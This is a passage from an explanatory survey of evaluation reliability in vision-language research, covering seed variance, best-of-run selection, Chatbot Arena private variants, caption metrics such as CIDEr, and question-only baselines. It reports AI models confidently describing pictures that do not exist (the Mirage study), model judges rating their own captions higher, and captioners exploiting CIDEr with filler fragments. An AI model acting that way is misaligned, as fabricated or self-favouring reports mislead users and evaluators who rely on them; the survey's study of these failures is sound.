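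In *LOOKBACK*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ways to select the best of several sampled answers to VQA v2 questions. As a baseline, they picked one answer at random from either 5 or 25. The size of the pool should not affect the score of a random pick on average, yet LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.57 with 5 answers and 60.40 with 25, and two other models differed by 1.2 and 0.8 points. Cho and colleagues sampled at a high temperature, 1.2, so scores in an ordinary evaluation would probably vary less.

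Asking each question K times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

Suppose a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question then reduces the variance of the model's score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

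Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. At zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. On true/false questions in the same example, it would therefore always be right where it had been right more than half the time, and always wrong elsewhere. The variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one sampled answer per question. The evaluation would therefore be no more precise, and repeating it would no longer help.

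### How much a score changes with retraining

In the largest experiment on training seeds, reported in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained the same small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. It ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a difference that Picard notes computer vision researchers would widely accept as an advance. Accuracy varied almost as much across another 500 runs with longer training, although the networks had stopped improving well before the end.

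Picard also trained three larger, pretrained networks on ImageNet, with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst runs were less than half a point apart. These figures probably understate the variation, because all 50 runs of a network started from the same pretrained values and differed only in the final layer and the order of the training data. The CIFAR-10 network was only about as accurate as the best systems of 2016.

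Tasks that combine pictures and text can be far less stable. *Where Does the Performance Improvement Come From?* (Rao, Qi and colleagues, 2022) examines image-text retrieval, in which a system finds the picture that matches a caption or the caption that matches a picture. Rao and colleagues trained models without image-text pretraining ten times each on Flickr30k, and the least stable model's scores spanned about ten points. The controlled study of five BERT-based models had found a similar outlier on the same dataset. Rao and colleagues suspect that many papers report the best of several runs, since the papers often don't describe how the score was obtained.

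*VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these results. It tests vision-language models on footage from sources such as warehouse and traffic cameras. Across three seeds of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks checked, and only 0.09 on video question answering. The choice of test items mattered much more, with 95% margins of 2.4 to 2.9 points on the 1,195 video questions.

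Bhat and colleagues evaluated a finished model three times at temperature zero, which leaves the seed very little to change. By contrast, Picard trained a new model for every seed, as did Rao and colleagues. Bhat and colleagues warn against using their seed figures to judge whether two models differ.

The size of the test also determines which kind of noise is larger. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting values, and tested them on thirteen text benchmarks. They observe that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% margin from test items. That margin is 1.96 standard errors, however, while their seed figure is a single standard deviation. Dividing the margins by 1.96 makes the two comparable:

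| Benchmark | Test items | Standard deviation across training seeds | Standard error from test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| ARC-C | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The choice of test items contributed more noise than the training seed on all seven benchmarks with fewer than 3,000 items, while the seed contributed more on five of the six larger ones. Adding items reduces the error from the choice of items, but it doesn't remove real differences between training runs. Those differences are therefore probably the larger problem on VQA test-standard, where the standard error is 0.12 points, whereas the choice of questions is usually the larger problem on a benchmark of a thousand questions.

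OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score on video question answering in *VANTAGE-Bench*, at 78.08. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 76.82, and each score has a margin of error of 2.38 points. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the 1.26-point lead would be about one standard error. The test is too small to show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better at the task.

Training luck can also dominate results on a small test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing sets of training data. They then repeated one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain. Three runs, one of which went badly wrong, give only a rough idea of the usual variation, but they were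 enough to undermine the earlier comparisons.

### The best of ten runs

If a team trains a system several times and reports the highest score, that score will on average be above what the system normally achieves. For runs that follow a bell curve, the expected excess is the standard deviation between runs multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with their number:

| Number of runs | Factor | Expected excess if the standard deviation is 0.3 points |
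|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

The 0.3 comes from the controlled study of five models, which measured variation between fine-tuning runs on two tasks other than VQA v2. The true figure for VQA v2 may be higher or lower, and the last column would change in proportion. Picard's results suggest that the method works quite well. For 10,000 runs the factor is 3.85, which predicts a best score 0.89 points above the average. The best seed scored 0.81 points above it.

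An excess of 0.46 points is larger than the 0.4 by which Kazemi and Elqursh set their VQA record in 2017. A margin of that size needs support from more than one run, though this doesn't mean their record was luck. If two teams have equally good systems, but one reports the best of ten runs and the other reports its only run, the first team has a ten in eleven chance of reporting the higher score, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest.

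Selecting the best run is different from combining runs in an ensemble. The thirty-network ensemble that won the 2017 challenge scored 4.67 points more than a single network. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, picking the best of thirty runs would gain only about 0.6 points on average, so luck can't explain the difference.

A team can also select a lucky run without meaning to. Picard points out that every small change to a network's design or settings works like a new seed, even if the change is useless. If researchers keep the changes that raise the score, some of their progress will be luck. The same happens across a field, because reviewers favour high scores. Major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, about the number of seeds Picard tested. Picard concludes that many results are probably overstated, not that the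 published methods don't work.

A team can remove part of the bias by choosing its best run on validation data and then scoring that run once on fresh questions. If the chosen model happens to be slightly better in general, it keeps that advantage, and users benefit. But the comparison is still unfair to a rival method whose team trained only one model.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies can select among finished models as well as training runs. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes and has a separate ranking for models that accept pictures. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings.

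*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies tested many unreleased variants of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models also compete on the site.

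To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere vision-language model, without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this in its published reply. It points out that the ratings of the two identical copies have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because if noise alone can move a model past four competitors, a company that may enter several copies and keep the best has an advantage over one that enters a single copy.

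The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues ran simulations in which testing more variants raised the best rating, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replies that the 100-point figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

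The margins on the identical copies, about 21 points either way, allow a rough check of Arena's figure of 11 points. If they are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 21 points too high on average. The standard error shrinks with more votes per variant, so Arena's figure is plausible for a well-tested model but too low for one that a company selects early. Any real differences between the variants would raise the best rating further, though Arena reasonably regards finding the best model as a purpose of testing.

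Arena also says that the bias disappears over time, because new visitors keep voting after a model's release. If a company selects a variant after 3,000 votes and the public adds 27,000 more, the lucky early votes make up only a tenth of the total. When a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena planned to label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Fixed benchmarks such as VQA and the Karpathy split get no new test items, so a lucky score stays in the tables.

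On fairness, Arena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories during the period they studied. They recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three.

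### What to report, and what it costs

Picard recommends reporting the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds. Miller recommends also reporting the number of questions and groups, and the standard error beside each score. When two models are compared, Miller would add the paired difference, its 95% interval and the correlation between their scores. A team claiming a record should also report how many versions it tried and how it chose the one it reports, so that readers can estimate how much of the margin could have come from selection.

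*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing, also from 2026, that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the correct margins of error are 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

The main objection is cost. Madaan and colleagues note that one trained model is enough to calculate the error from test items, while the error from seeds requires several expensive training runs. Even a modest study can be out of reach. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a standard formula for the number of runs each method needs:

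runs per method ≈ 2 × (3.24 × standard deviation / difference)².

To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual significance level, one group of researchers needed about 11 runs per method for their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one, but they could not do that many in either case. On VQA, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a team would need 8 runs of each system to detect a half-point improvement and 48 to detect one of 0.2 points, which is impractical for a company's largest model.

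The objection applies only to retraining. Standard errors, paired comparisons and a count of the versions tried require no extra training, and *evalci* automates the statistics using decades-old methods. Having a model answer each test question several times takes far less compute than training it again. If a method adds only a final training stage, a team can repeat that stage with several seeds and reuse the same pretrained model, although this misses any variation from pretraining. A team can also compare the old and new methods on smaller models, where ten runs are feasible, and train the large model once.

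## What the caption score rewards

The fifth premise of a record claim is that a higher score goes with better captions. On COCO the headline score is usually CIDEr, and papers often report four others beside it:

- BLEU measures what share of a caption's word sequences occur in the reference captions, and penalises captions that are too short.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that a caption and a reference share in the same order, ignoring any words in between.
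- METEOR pairs up the words of a caption and a reference, accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and gives more credit when the matching words stand together.
- SPICE turns captions into lists of objects, attributes and relations, such as "girl", "young girl" and "girl on court", and measures how far the lists agree.

Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, counted 71 automatic scores in 314 captioning papers, but the vast majority relied on these five. All five compare a generated caption with reference captions, without using the image.

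### How CIDEr-D works

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed the score to measure how closely a caption matches what most people write about a picture. The calculation begins by listing every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the caption and in each reference. Each sequence then gets a weight:

weight = (its share of the sentence's sequences of that length) × ln(number of images / number of images whose references contain it).

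In a test set of 5,000 images, the logarithm is 8.5 for a sequence that appears in one image's references, 4.6 for one that appears in the references of 50 images, and zero for one that appears in the references of every image. A match on "fire hydrant" therefore counts for much more than a match on "on a".

Each sentence becomes a list of weights, and the program compares two lists by cosine similarity. It multiplies the two weights of each shared sequence, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose a caption and a reference each have two sequences, with weights 3 and 4, so that each list has length 5. The similarity is 16/25 = 0.64 if they share only the sequence with weight 4, and 9/25 = 0.36 if they share only the one with weight 3.

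CIDEr averages the similarity over the references and over the four sequence lengths. The COCO server's variant, CIDEr-D, adds protection against captions that score well but read badly. Plain CIDEr treats "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" as one word, whereas CIDEr-D treats them as different, so a wrong form loses points. Plain CIDEr also sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated likely words. CIDEr-D therefore lowers the score when the caption and the reference differ in length. Because a system could still pad a caption to the right length by repeating itself, CIDEr-D also limits ("clips") the credit for a sequence to the amount that the reference supports. For sequences of n words and m references, the formula is

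CIDEr-Dₙ = (10/m) × Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/72) × [min(c, sⱼ) · sⱼ] / (|c| × |sⱼ|).

Here c and sⱼ are the lists of weights for the caption and the j-th reference, |c| and |sⱼ| are their lengths as vectors, and dⱼ is the difference in word count between the caption and that reference. A difference of three words leaves 88% of the credit, six words leave 61% and twelve leave 14%. The factor of 10 only brings the numbers closer to those of other scores. Papers multiply the result by 100, so the theoretical maximum is 1,000, and a score of 120 means an average similarity of 0.12 after the penalties.

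Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure how similar a caption is to a typical human description. They note that the most similar caption is often not the one people judge to be the best. In their test, workers saw a reference sentence and two other captions, without the picture, and chose the caption more similar to the reference. With 48 references per picture, CIDEr agreed with the workers on 84% of pairs.

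That average includes easy pairs in which one caption described a different picture, and CIDEr was right on 99.7% of those. When machines had written both captions, as on a leaderboard, it was right on 72.2%. In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with five references, the usual number on COCO, and CIDEr was right on 64.6% of the machine-written pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

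### The fire hydrant

*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of how much a single word can change a caption's score. For a picture of a burst fire hydrant, the machine caption "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" scored 139.2. Another machine caption, with "spraying" instead of "spewing", scored 205.2. A person's caption, which also mentioned that the hydrant was "busted" and that the water was "creating a rainbow", scored 120.5.

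The reference captions presumably used "spraying" more often. The machine caption has nine words, which form 30 sequences of one to four words. The verb is the fifth word, so changing it alters one single word, two pairs, three triples and four of the six four-word sequences, or ten sequences in total. All six four-word sequences together make up a quarter of the score.

The person's caption has 14 words, so the length penalty alone would remove 29% of its credit against a nine-word reference. If the references don't mention the rainbow, each sequence containing "rainbow" also increases |c| without adding to the matches. These sequences are rare and have high weights, so the loss is large. The weighting that rewards informative words therefore penalises them when the reference writers didn't use them.

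The safest caption mentions only what everyone would mention. Chen and colleagues found that people are likely to mention an elephant in a picture but use adjectives such as "bright" inconsistently. Adding an adjective, even a correct one, therefore risks lowering a system's score.

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues give examples of word overlap overstating and understating how similar two captions are in meaning. A caption about a girl on a tennis court and one about a giraffe in a field share the phrase "standing on top of a", which raises their similarity on the older scores. Two captions of the same picture, one about a pot of "diced veggies" and the other about a pan of "chopped vegetables", have almost no words in common.

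### Training on CIDEr

Ordinary training cannot use CIDEr directly, because the formula scores whole sentences and does not change smoothly as the network's parameters change. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) found an efficient way around this in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, and the 2018 attention system later used it as its final training stage. For each training picture, the network writes one caption in its usual way, taking the most probable word each time, and another by drawing each word at random according to its probability. Training then makes the random caption more probable if its CIDEr-D score is higher than the usual caption's and less probable if it is lower, in proportion to the difference. The method is called "self-critical" because the random caption is measured against the network's own usual one.

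On the COCO server with five references, an ensemble of four such networks raised the record from 104.9 to 114.7. A comparison on the Karpathy split isolates the effect better, because it uses the same network before and after the extra stage. Rennie and colleagues also tried other scores as the training target:

| Final training target | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicting the next word | 90.9 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 52.3 |
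| CIDEr | 106.3 | 25.5 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 31.6 | 55.4 |

The gain of 15.4 CIDEr points is far too large to be chance, since a related network's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across four seeds. But each metric was highest for the network trained to maximize it. Training on METEOR gave the best METEOR score and lowered CIDEr by ten points. With the same design and the same pictures, the CIDEr score ranged from 80.5 to 106.3 depending on the metric used in training.

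Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, but this is limited evidence that the captions improved, because all four measure overlap with the same references. Rennie and colleagues' other evidence is their own reading of the captions. On pictures of objects in odd places, such as a boat on the side of a building, they found the captions from CIDEr-trained attention networks more accurate. On ordinary COCO pictures, where training on CIDEr had produced a gain of more than ten points, they found all their systems about equally good.

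The training also exploited a weakness in the score. At first, most of the improvement came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", despite the protections in CIDEr-D. Many references contain these words, so a caption that ends in "with a" can gain matches without naming anything. Rennie and colleagues solved the problem by counting the end of the sentence as a word. Hardly any reference ends in "with a", so a caption that does then loses credit.

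Some of their published examples still end awkwardly. For a picture of a red car standing in water, the top caption before CIDEr training put the car "on the side of a body of water". Afterwards it was "a red car is in the water with a city". The new caption places the car correctly, but few people would mention the city that way.

CIDEr training also made the networks assign higher probabilities to the words in their top captions. For a picture of a gull-like bird, an ensemble's top caption was "a white bird flying over a body of water" both before and after the training, but the typical probability of each word, calculated from the published averages, rose from about 63% to 98%. With probabilities this high, a network will rarely produce a less common wording.

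The caption score is likely to encourage generic captions. Kasai and colleagues give the example of a photo of a tennis player celebrating in front of a crowd. Three of the four systems they tested wrote "A man holding a tennis racket on a tennis court", while a person described the player's excitement. They did not test how much of this comes from training on CIDEr and how much from learning from the same plain captions.

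### The THUMB ratings

Kasai and colleagues used a rating method called THUMB to check whether CIDEr agrees with careful human judgement. They drew 500 images at random from the Karpathy test split and collected five captions for each, four from different systems and one from a person. The oldest system was Up-Down, the 2018 attention system. The others were Unified-VLP and two sizes of VinVL, all pretrained on millions of image-text pairs.

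Raters scored each caption from 1 to 5 on precision (whether its content is correct) and on recall (how much of the picture's important content it covers). The total is the average of the two, minus small penalties for bad English, wordiness or offensive descriptions of people. An error counts only against precision. If the picture shows an otter with two frisbees, a caption about a dog with two pink and yellow frisbees gets 3 for precision and 5 for recall. "There is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall, so its total is lower.

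| Source of the captions | Precision | Recall | Total | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 111.5 | 23.7 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 141.8 | 26.4 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 138.4 | 25.6 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 128.5 | 24.3 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 110.7 | 21.0 |

CIDEr ranks the four systems in the same order as the raters did, but it badly underrates the human captions. They get almost the same CIDEr score as Up-Down's captions, although the raters scored them 0.68 points higher. The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the program scored every caption against the same four references, which did not include the human caption being tested.

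This is probably because the four systems learned from the same COCO captions and write in a similar style, so differences between their scores mostly reflect errors and omissions. People vary their wording and mention unusual details, both of which lower a caption's CIDEr score.

CIDEr and the ratings put the systems in the same order, but that is less reassuring for small leads. From Up-Down to VinVL-large, CIDEr rises by 31.1 points and the rating by 0.37, so one CIDEr point corresponds to roughly 0.012 rating points. At that rate, the Meshed-Memory Transformer's 2.5-point lead on the Karpathy split would correspond to 0.03 on the five-point scale. The systems' ratings have 90% margins of ±0.04 or ±0.05. The ratings therefore do not confirm even that VinVL-large is better than VinVL-base, although its CIDEr score is 3.4 points higher.

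Four of the paper's authors rated the captions, which they saw in shuffled order without knowing which system had written which. One person scored each caption, and another checked the score and changed it where necessary. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall. The checker started from the first person's scores, so two independent raters would probably have agreed less. The raters may also have recognised some human captions by their style. Still, the gap of 0.31 between people and the best system is several times the margin of error.

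THUMB also shows that a caption score can lose its validity as systems change. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues had compared scores with workers' judgements of 15 entries to the 2015 COCO competition and a set of human captions. SPICE correlated at 0.88 with how often workers judged a source's captions at least as good as a person's, compared with 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. Only SPICE ranked the human captions first. In THUMB, however, SPICE ranks human captions below those of three of the four newer systems. The 0.88 correlation may have depended heavily on the human captions, which were one of only 16 data points.

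Regular human ratings would reveal such changes, but captioning papers increasingly omit them. Of the 314 papers that Berger and colleagues examined, 94 included a human evaluation. Only 19 of those reported statistical significance, and six reported how well the raters agreed.

### Scores that use the picture

CLIPScore, introduced in 2021, needs no reference captions. It uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, to turn the picture and the caption each into a list of numbers. The score is higher when the two lists are more alike. A correct detail can therefore raise the score even if no reference caption mentions it.

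In THUMB, CLIPScore scored human-written captions highest, at 0.791 against 0.784 for VinVL-large, a much narrower lead than in the human ratings. For individual captions, its correlation with the recall ratings was 0.28, compared with 0.11 for CIDEr. Its correlation with the precision ratings was 0.17, slightly below CIDEr's 0.21. CLIPScore is thus better at detecting omissions than errors in a caption.

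Berger and colleagues compared 15 scores with human ratings on five datasets. CLIPScore matched the ratings clearly better than CIDEr on four of them and slightly worse on the fifth. They also used a dataset in which people had corrected machine captions. The corrected version scored higher 80.8% of the time with CLIPScore and 54.3% with CIDEr, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A correction often changes only a word or two, and it raises the CIDEr score only if the references use the new words.

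Berger and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of nine scores to human ratings, and it had the highest correlation on all five datasets. When a caption correctly mentions something the references omit, a reference-based score tends to be too low and an image-based one too high, so a combination comes closer to the human rating.

### Long captions

Current vision-language models can describe a picture in a paragraph or more, while COCO captions average about ten words. CIDEr-D works poorly for long descriptions. If a description is 20 words longer or shorter than the reference, the length penalty cuts its credit to 0.4% of the original value. People can also describe a complex scene in many ways, so even two good descriptions share few long word sequences.

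In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected human preferences instead. They first asked people to rate long captions from 1 to 5, but the raters agreed poorly because most captions covered the main content. They then switched to votes between pairs of captions with hidden sources, as on Chatbot Arena. Graduate students in language processing made 6,522 comparisons of captions from 14 models and humans, spending an average of 142 seconds on each. The students were instructed to reward accuracy and coverage, and to penalise invented objects heavily.

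Cheng and colleagues then checked how well automatic methods reproduced the votes. Some were model judges, vision-language models that receive the picture and the captions and pick the better caption.

| Method | Agreement on single comparisons | Agreement on the closest contests | Rank correlation across 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | 0.355 | −0.574 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | 0.387 | −0.279 |
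| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.387 | 0.275 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.785 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 0.585 | 0.521 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.930 |
| Another person | 0.683 | 0.620 | not applicable |

With only 14 models, CIDEr's negative correlation could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that CIDEr is not useful for predicting these rankings. CLIPScore did even worse. The original CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so the score leaves out the end of a long description. A version for longer text did only a little better, with a rank correlation of −0.226.

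GPT-4o ranked the models almost as the voters did. It was much less reliable on single comparisons, and on the closest ones it agreed with people only slightly more often than a rule of always choosing the longer caption did. Individual errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons if they don't favour particular models. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's judgements shifted a model's win rate by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for METEOR. A 4.4-point shift could still reverse the order of two closely ranked models.

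The votes may also be biased, in their case toward longer captions. Cheng and colleagues told voters to disregard length and to mark down a caption that was noticeably too long, yet the longer caption usually won when the models were far apart in ability. Longer captions may have contained more correct detail, but the votes alone can't show how much of the preference was for detail and how much for length.

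A larger collection separates these qualities. Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *VELA*, gathered 32,246 ratings of long captions from 1,020 people, who judged level of detail, correctness and fluency separately. In one of their two test sets, the rank correlations with these ratings (1 for perfect agreement) were:

| Method | Detail | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
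| CLIPScore | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o as judge, no references | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| VELA, trained on such ratings | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| People | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

As a judge, GPT-4o came close to human performance on detail but was weaker on correctness, so a judge may reward a rich description and miss some of its mistakes. Matsuda and colleagues describe the performance of their own scoring program, VELA, as superhuman. It clearly exceeded human performance on fluency in both test sets, but people agreed poorly on fluency. On detail, it matched people in this set and beat them in the other. It did not beat them on correctness in either set.

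Speed helps explain why the older scores are still used. In these tests, CIDEr took 1.3 milliseconds per caption and GPT-4o took about two seconds. Scoring one caption for each of the 5,000 images in the Karpathy test split, one after another, would take a few seconds with CIDEr and nearly three hours with GPT-4o.

### Judges that favour their own captions

A model judge may also be biased toward captions written by itself or by a related model. This is hard to measure, because a model that gives its own captions high scores may just write good ones. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) separated bias from caption quality by having twelve models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored every caption with and without references, which gave 1,296,000 scores.

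They arranged the average scores in a table with one row per writer and one column per judge. They first rescaled each column to make strict and generous judges comparable, then rescaled each row to remove differences in quality between writers. The resulting scores show whether a judge rates a particular writer higher or lower than the other judges do.

All twelve models rated their own captions higher than the other judges did on average. If each result were an independent coin toss, this would happen about once in 4,000 times. InternVL2.5-8B showed the strongest preference for its own captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own caption a high score although the caption described something that was not in the picture. A model that misreads a picture while writing a caption may well misread it the same way while judging.

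The favouritism extended to captions from related models. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, favoured those from other models in the LLaVA family. Koyama and colleagues suspect that shared components and overlapping training data cause this. The rescaled figures show which preferences exist but not how many points they add to a score, so they can't be used to correct a published ranking.

Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining several judges, without losing agreement with human ratings. Such a panel helps less if its judges are related to one another or to a model being judged. CapArena's automatic version, which costs about $4 per model, uses GPT-4o as its only judge and also as one of the three models it compares each new model with. Its ranking of 14 models had a correlation of 0.943 with the human ranking, so any bias had little effect on the overall order. Bias could matter more when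 an OpenAI model and a competitor have nearly equal scores. A company reporting a narrow lead could test for this by repeating the comparison with judges from unrelated developers.

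## Questions that can be answered without the picture

The sixth premise of a record claim is that answering the test items requires the picture. This matters mainly for question answering, because the wording of a question often suggests a likely answer. In the first VQA dataset, according to Goyal and colleagues, the correct answer was "tennis" for 41% of the questions starting "What sport is" and "2" for 39% of those starting "How many". Researchers call such patterns language priors.

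Some priors reflect facts about the world, such as most bananas being yellow, while others come from how the questions were written. The workers who wrote them could see the picture, so they asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only when there was one. A system that answers "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a", ignoring the rest of the question, scores 87% on those questions.

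### Question-only scores on the two VQA datasets

The simplest way to measure language priors is to train a network on the questions and answers alone. Agrawal and colleagues did this for the first dataset, with these results on test-dev:

| System | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 29.66 |
| Picture only | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 | 28.13 |
| Question only | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 | 50.39 |
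| Question and picture | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 | 57.75 |

The question-only network reached 87% of the full network's score. The picture added about two points on yes/no and number questions, and 13 points on the rest.

People scored 83.30 on test-standard with the picture but only 40.81 without it, about ten points below the question-only network. The network probably did better because it had learned from about 370,000 questions how the workers tended to answer, while people had only common sense. A question-only score therefore reflects regularities peculiar to the dataset as well as common sense.

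Goyal and colleagues suspect that language priors also made very different systems look alike in the 2016 VQA challenge. The top four entries were within 0.15 points of one another on yes/no questions but 7.03 points apart on "other" questions.

VQA v2 balances answers question by question, by pairing similar pictures that have different answers to the same question. Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers across the whole dataset would not be enough, because questions starting "Is there a clock" could still have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, as they did in the first VQA dataset.

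Goyal and colleagues compared systems on the old and new validation questions:

| System | Old training, old test | Old training, new test | New training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
| Similar network with the picture | 54.40 | 47.56 | 51.62 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 challenge | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

The picture's contribution, measured as the gap between the first two rows, rose from 6.2 points on the old dataset to 8.6 on the new one. The improvement is modest, and part of it may come from the new training set being twice as large.

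On VQA v2's test-standard split, a question-only network still scored 44.26, compared with 62.27 for MCB, which also uses the image. Guessing can still work because some questions have no second picture, and even in a perfect pair a guess can be right for one of the two. VQA-CP addresses the problem more directly by making the common answers differ between training and testing, but this created the new loopholes described earlier.

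The pairs also show how much a system responds to a change of picture. When trained on the old data, one attention network gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of pairs and answered both correctly in 13.5%. When it was trained on the new data, those figures were 49.4% and 17.7%.

### The Mirage study

A vision-language model can usually answer a question without its picture, so researchers can run a no-image control on the finished model instead of training a second one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three in medicine and biology (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They removed the pictures or video frames but kept the prompts, including the instruction to answer from the image or video.

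On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The figure ranged from 60 to 99% across the benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

A model's confident description of a picture is poor evidence that it used the picture. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 further questions, in 20 categories, about pictures that did not exist. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate was 90 to 100% when the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting detail. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage.

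Newer models also do well without pictures. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that recent models scored 57 to 94% on its 960 multiple-choice questions with the pictures and 49 to 60% without them. GPT-6-Luna's score, for example, fell from 88.4% to 54.3%.

#### A text-only model on a chest X-ray test

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to answer without pictures. They fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out test questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it had probably not seen the test questions before fine-tuning.

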